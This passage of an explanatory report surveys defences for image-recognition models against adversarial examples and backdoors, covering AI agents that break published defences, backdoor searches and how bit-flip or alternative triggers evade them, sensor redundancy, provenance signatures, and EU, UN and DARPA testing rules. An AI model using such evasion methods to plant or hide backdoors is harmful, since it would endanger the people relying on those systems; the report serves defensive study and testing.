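*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports a high score, 76.63% on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures, for a defence that makes random choices. That score deserves caution. The researchers averaged the gradient over 20 draws, but their test differs from the one used for the leaderboard's ranking, and outsiders have had only since September to look for a better attack.

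AI agents have begun to automate adaptive attacks, which Tramèr and colleagues had argued was impossible because each defence needs its own attack. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) found in *AutoAdvExBench* that a group of agents broke 37% of real published defences and 87% of simplified ones written as exercises. Those agents used models from 2025 and earlier, so current ones may well break more. More capable agents would help developers test their defences before release, but attackers can use the same agents.

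*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no defence yet combines proof of robustness, strong protection in practice and the ability to scale to large models that handle both images and text.

### Screening for backdoors

Developers need separate checks for backdoors, because a model that resists altered pictures can still contain one. They can filter suspicious examples out of the training data or search a finished model for a trigger. For each label, a typical search looks for the smallest pattern that makes the model give every picture that label. If a tiny square is enough for "speed limit" while every other label needs a pattern that covers half the picture, the square may be a trigger.

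Abbasi and colleagues find that such tools often work against a fixed patch but struggle with triggers that differ from picture to picture, and with backdoors that the attacker wrote directly into the weights or that came with a public image encoder. In some experiments, attackers prepared a model so that flipping a single bit in the computer's memory switched the backdoor on. A search before the flip would find nothing. Finding and repairing a backdoor may not be enough either, because Abad and colleagues could still activate repaired models with alternative triggers.

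Checking every picture while the model is in use takes time and produces false alarms. At 30 frames a second, a check that wrongly flags 0.1% of frames would interrupt a car's camera 108 times an hour.

### Secrecy and provenance records

A company can make an attack harder to prepare by hiding its model, its training data and the exact scores, though the evidence for this is mixed. In RAND's CIFAR-10 test, the attacker's lack of inside knowledge made the attack only about ten percentage points less effective. However, most patterns calculated on public detectors failed on commercial cars. Secrecy also keeps out independent researchers who might report a weakness, and it is permanently lost once somebody copies the model or leaks its weights.

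Defences that hide a model's training data tend to make the model easier to fool. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found that measures of a model's resistance to adversarial examples predict fairly well how much of its training data an attacker can reconstruct. Simple attacks adapted to defences that had seemed to escape this trade-off recovered substantially more data. A hospital that uses a defence to hide patients' faces in the training data should therefore retest how easily someone can fool the model.

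A provenance record is signed data that shows where an image came from and how it has changed. A satellite operator might create one as follows:

1. The operator's computer calculates a hash, a short number that depends on every part of the image file.
2. It signs the hash with a secret key and attaches the signature to the file.
3. The recipient recalculates the hash and checks the signature with the operator's public key.

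If anyone removes a building from an image or adds faint adversarial changes, the image no longer matches its original hash. Content Credentials, an open standard, also lets editing software sign a list of the changes it makes. If the makers of a face dataset published a hash for each picture along with its web link, users would notice when the owner of an expired domain substituted something else, but they would also reject harmless copies that a website had recompressed.

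The mathematics of digital signatures is well tested, but there is little evidence about how often newsrooms or aid agencies check them. Many websites strip the signed record when a user uploads a picture, so a missing record does not show that the picture is fake. A valid signature does not rule out a staged scene, because a satellite would also sign an image of a wooden decoy launcher or an adversarial patch on a roof.

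### Checks across sensors, scales and frames

When an attack reaches the model, a second measurement may expose the error, unless both measurements fail at the same time.

Suppose a warehouse has a colour camera and a thermal camera, and each misses 10% of intruders. The alarm sounds if either camera detects someone. If their errors were independent, only 1% of intruders would get past both. But suppose one intruder in ten hides under a heavy blanket, which conceals the body's shape and heat. The figures are invented, and the cameras err independently among intruders with blankets and among those without.

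| Intruders | Share of all intruders | Each camera misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a blanket | 10% | 82% | 67.2% |
| Without a blanket | 90% | 2% | 0.04% |
| All | 100% | 10% | 6.8% |

The second camera now reduces missed intruders from 10% to 6.8% instead of 1%. For two sensors that each miss a share *p*, the general formula is

share that both miss = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

where *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 for independent errors and 1 for sensors that always fail together. In this example it is 0.64.

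Even 6.8%, the average from ordinary nights, is too optimistic against a deliberate attacker. Once burglars learn about the blanket, all of them will bring one, and both cameras will miss 67% of them.

A second sensor costs money and adds false alarms. If each camera raises a false alarm on 1% of nights, independently of the other, the pair will do so on almost 2%. Requiring both cameras to agree would nearly eliminate false alarms, but the system would then miss 13.2% of intruders, more than either camera alone.

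Checking the same picture at several scales can defeat a pattern that works only at a certain size. Shrinking the picture might blur away a patch's detail, much as height did in RAND's drone test, but small objects disappear too. A car 15 pixels long in a satellite image would be less than four pixels long at quarter scale. An attacker can also prepare for several scales, as Xie and colleagues did with the nested patterns on their umbrellas.

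Comparing frames helps when an attack works only from some angles, and remembering earlier sightings probably helped commercial cars resist the patterns that Wang and colleagues tested. But a system that waits for five consistent frames at 30 frames a second reacts a sixth of a second later, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 4.6 metres. Successive frames are also so alike that all five may contain the same error.

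### Human review

A person can recognise many errors that would fool several models at once. Omnilert's reviewers filtered out nearly all the objects its gun detector flagged, but the Kenwood case showed that a correction helps only if everyone who saw the first alert also notices the correction.

Reviewers also need enough time for each case. An officer with little more than a minute per target can confirm that a building stands at the coordinates but probably cannot find out whether it has become a school. People who see a long run of correct reports tend to stop checking them carefully.

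Spot checks of unflagged pictures do little against a hiding attack. In the earlier missile launcher example, an attack left 30 launchers among nearly a million unflagged patches of ground. If analysts checked 1,000 of those patches at random, they would have about a 3% chance of finding any launchers.

### Limiting what an error can do

The last defence is to assume that the model will sometimes be wrong and limit the harm its errors can cause. A drone that follows a target can be programmed to stay a fixed distance from any obstacle, regardless of its tracker's output. A delivery robot that travels at 3 km/h instead of 6 km/h hits a pedestrian with a quarter of the kinetic energy. A school can avoid using cameras to infer its pupils' emotions, as the EU's ban on emotion recognition in education requires.

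These limits work even against attacks nobody has thought of, because they do not depend on how the model fails. But they make the product slower or less useful, and the safe action is not always obvious. A car that stops whenever its sensors disagree is safe in a car park but may cause a collision on a motorway, and an attacker could trigger the stop on purpose.

### Robustness in the EU's AI Act

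Article 15 of the AI Act makes several of these defences a legal duty for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their working life. Providers must state each system's accuracy in its instructions for use. The article lists backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned data, tampered pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. A separate article requires that people be able to oversee the system and warns against relying too heavily on its output.

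The Act sets no minimum score. A model that withstands 74% of attacks in a laboratory could be adequate for one product and not for another, depending on the risks. Companies are waiting for technical standards to make the duty more specific, and delays to those standards were one reason the duty was postponed. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's own list, such as recruitment, education and emotion recognition. For AI that serves as a safety component in products under other EU safety laws, such as lifts and machinery, the date is now 2 August 2028. Providers who break these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower limit for small companies.

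The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Article 15 therefore imposes no duties on the maker of a model used only for military analysis of satellite images, even though attacks on such a model could have very serious consequences. If the maker also sold the model for a civilian use on the high-risk list, the Act would cover that use.

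The EU's Cyber Resilience Act also covers ordinary products, including most devices and software that connect to a network, such as security cameras. Its main duties begin on 11 December 2027, when makers must fix vulnerabilities and supply security updates. They could struggle to do this for adversarial weaknesses, because retraining may leave much of the problem in place.

### Vehicle cybersecurity rules

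Article 15 does not apply directly to cars, but the European Commission must take the article's requirements into account when it writes technical rules for vehicles. The main existing rule is UN Regulation No. 155, which the EU has enforced for new vehicle types since July 2022 and for all new vehicles since July 2024. Before a carmaker can sell a model, it must show the authorities that it identifies cyber risks, tests its protections, monitors attacks on cars already on the road and responds to them.

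The regulation's list of threats mostly concerns communications, software updates and stored data. It includes tampering with a sensor's reading, for instance by holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor, but does not name adversarial patterns on road signs. A carmaker that takes its duty to assess risks seriously should consider them anyway. The United States does not apply the regulation, but its road safety agency publishes voluntary cybersecurity advice for carmakers.

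### Testing military systems

Armed forces have to set their own tests. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, runs a programme called Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) to build a model "red team", a group that attacks its own side's systems to find their weaknesses. ExecutiveGov's *DARPA Announces Securing AI for Battlefield Effective Robustness Program* describes the targets as autonomous aircraft and ground vehicles that the military could field within one to three years.

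DARPA's reason for the programme is that nobody has practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, so the risks to battlefield systems remain largely unknown. Secret demonstrations could be an exception. DARPA's reasoning supports the sceptics as much as the alarmists. Nathaniel Bastian, the programme's manager, told DARPA that the main gap is in understanding how an enemy could combine different attacks to cause real harm.

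The planned tests address several weaknesses of earlier research. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the ground vehicle carries colour cameras and a laser scanner, and the drone carries colour and thermal cameras. The red team must consider effects on more than one sensor, so the tests could show how often two sensors fail together. The team will also receive different amounts of information about the systems, which should help measure how well secrecy protects them outside a laboratory.

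*BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, February 2026) reported that BAE Systems had won a $3.9 million contract under the programme. DARPA does not appear to have published test results yet.
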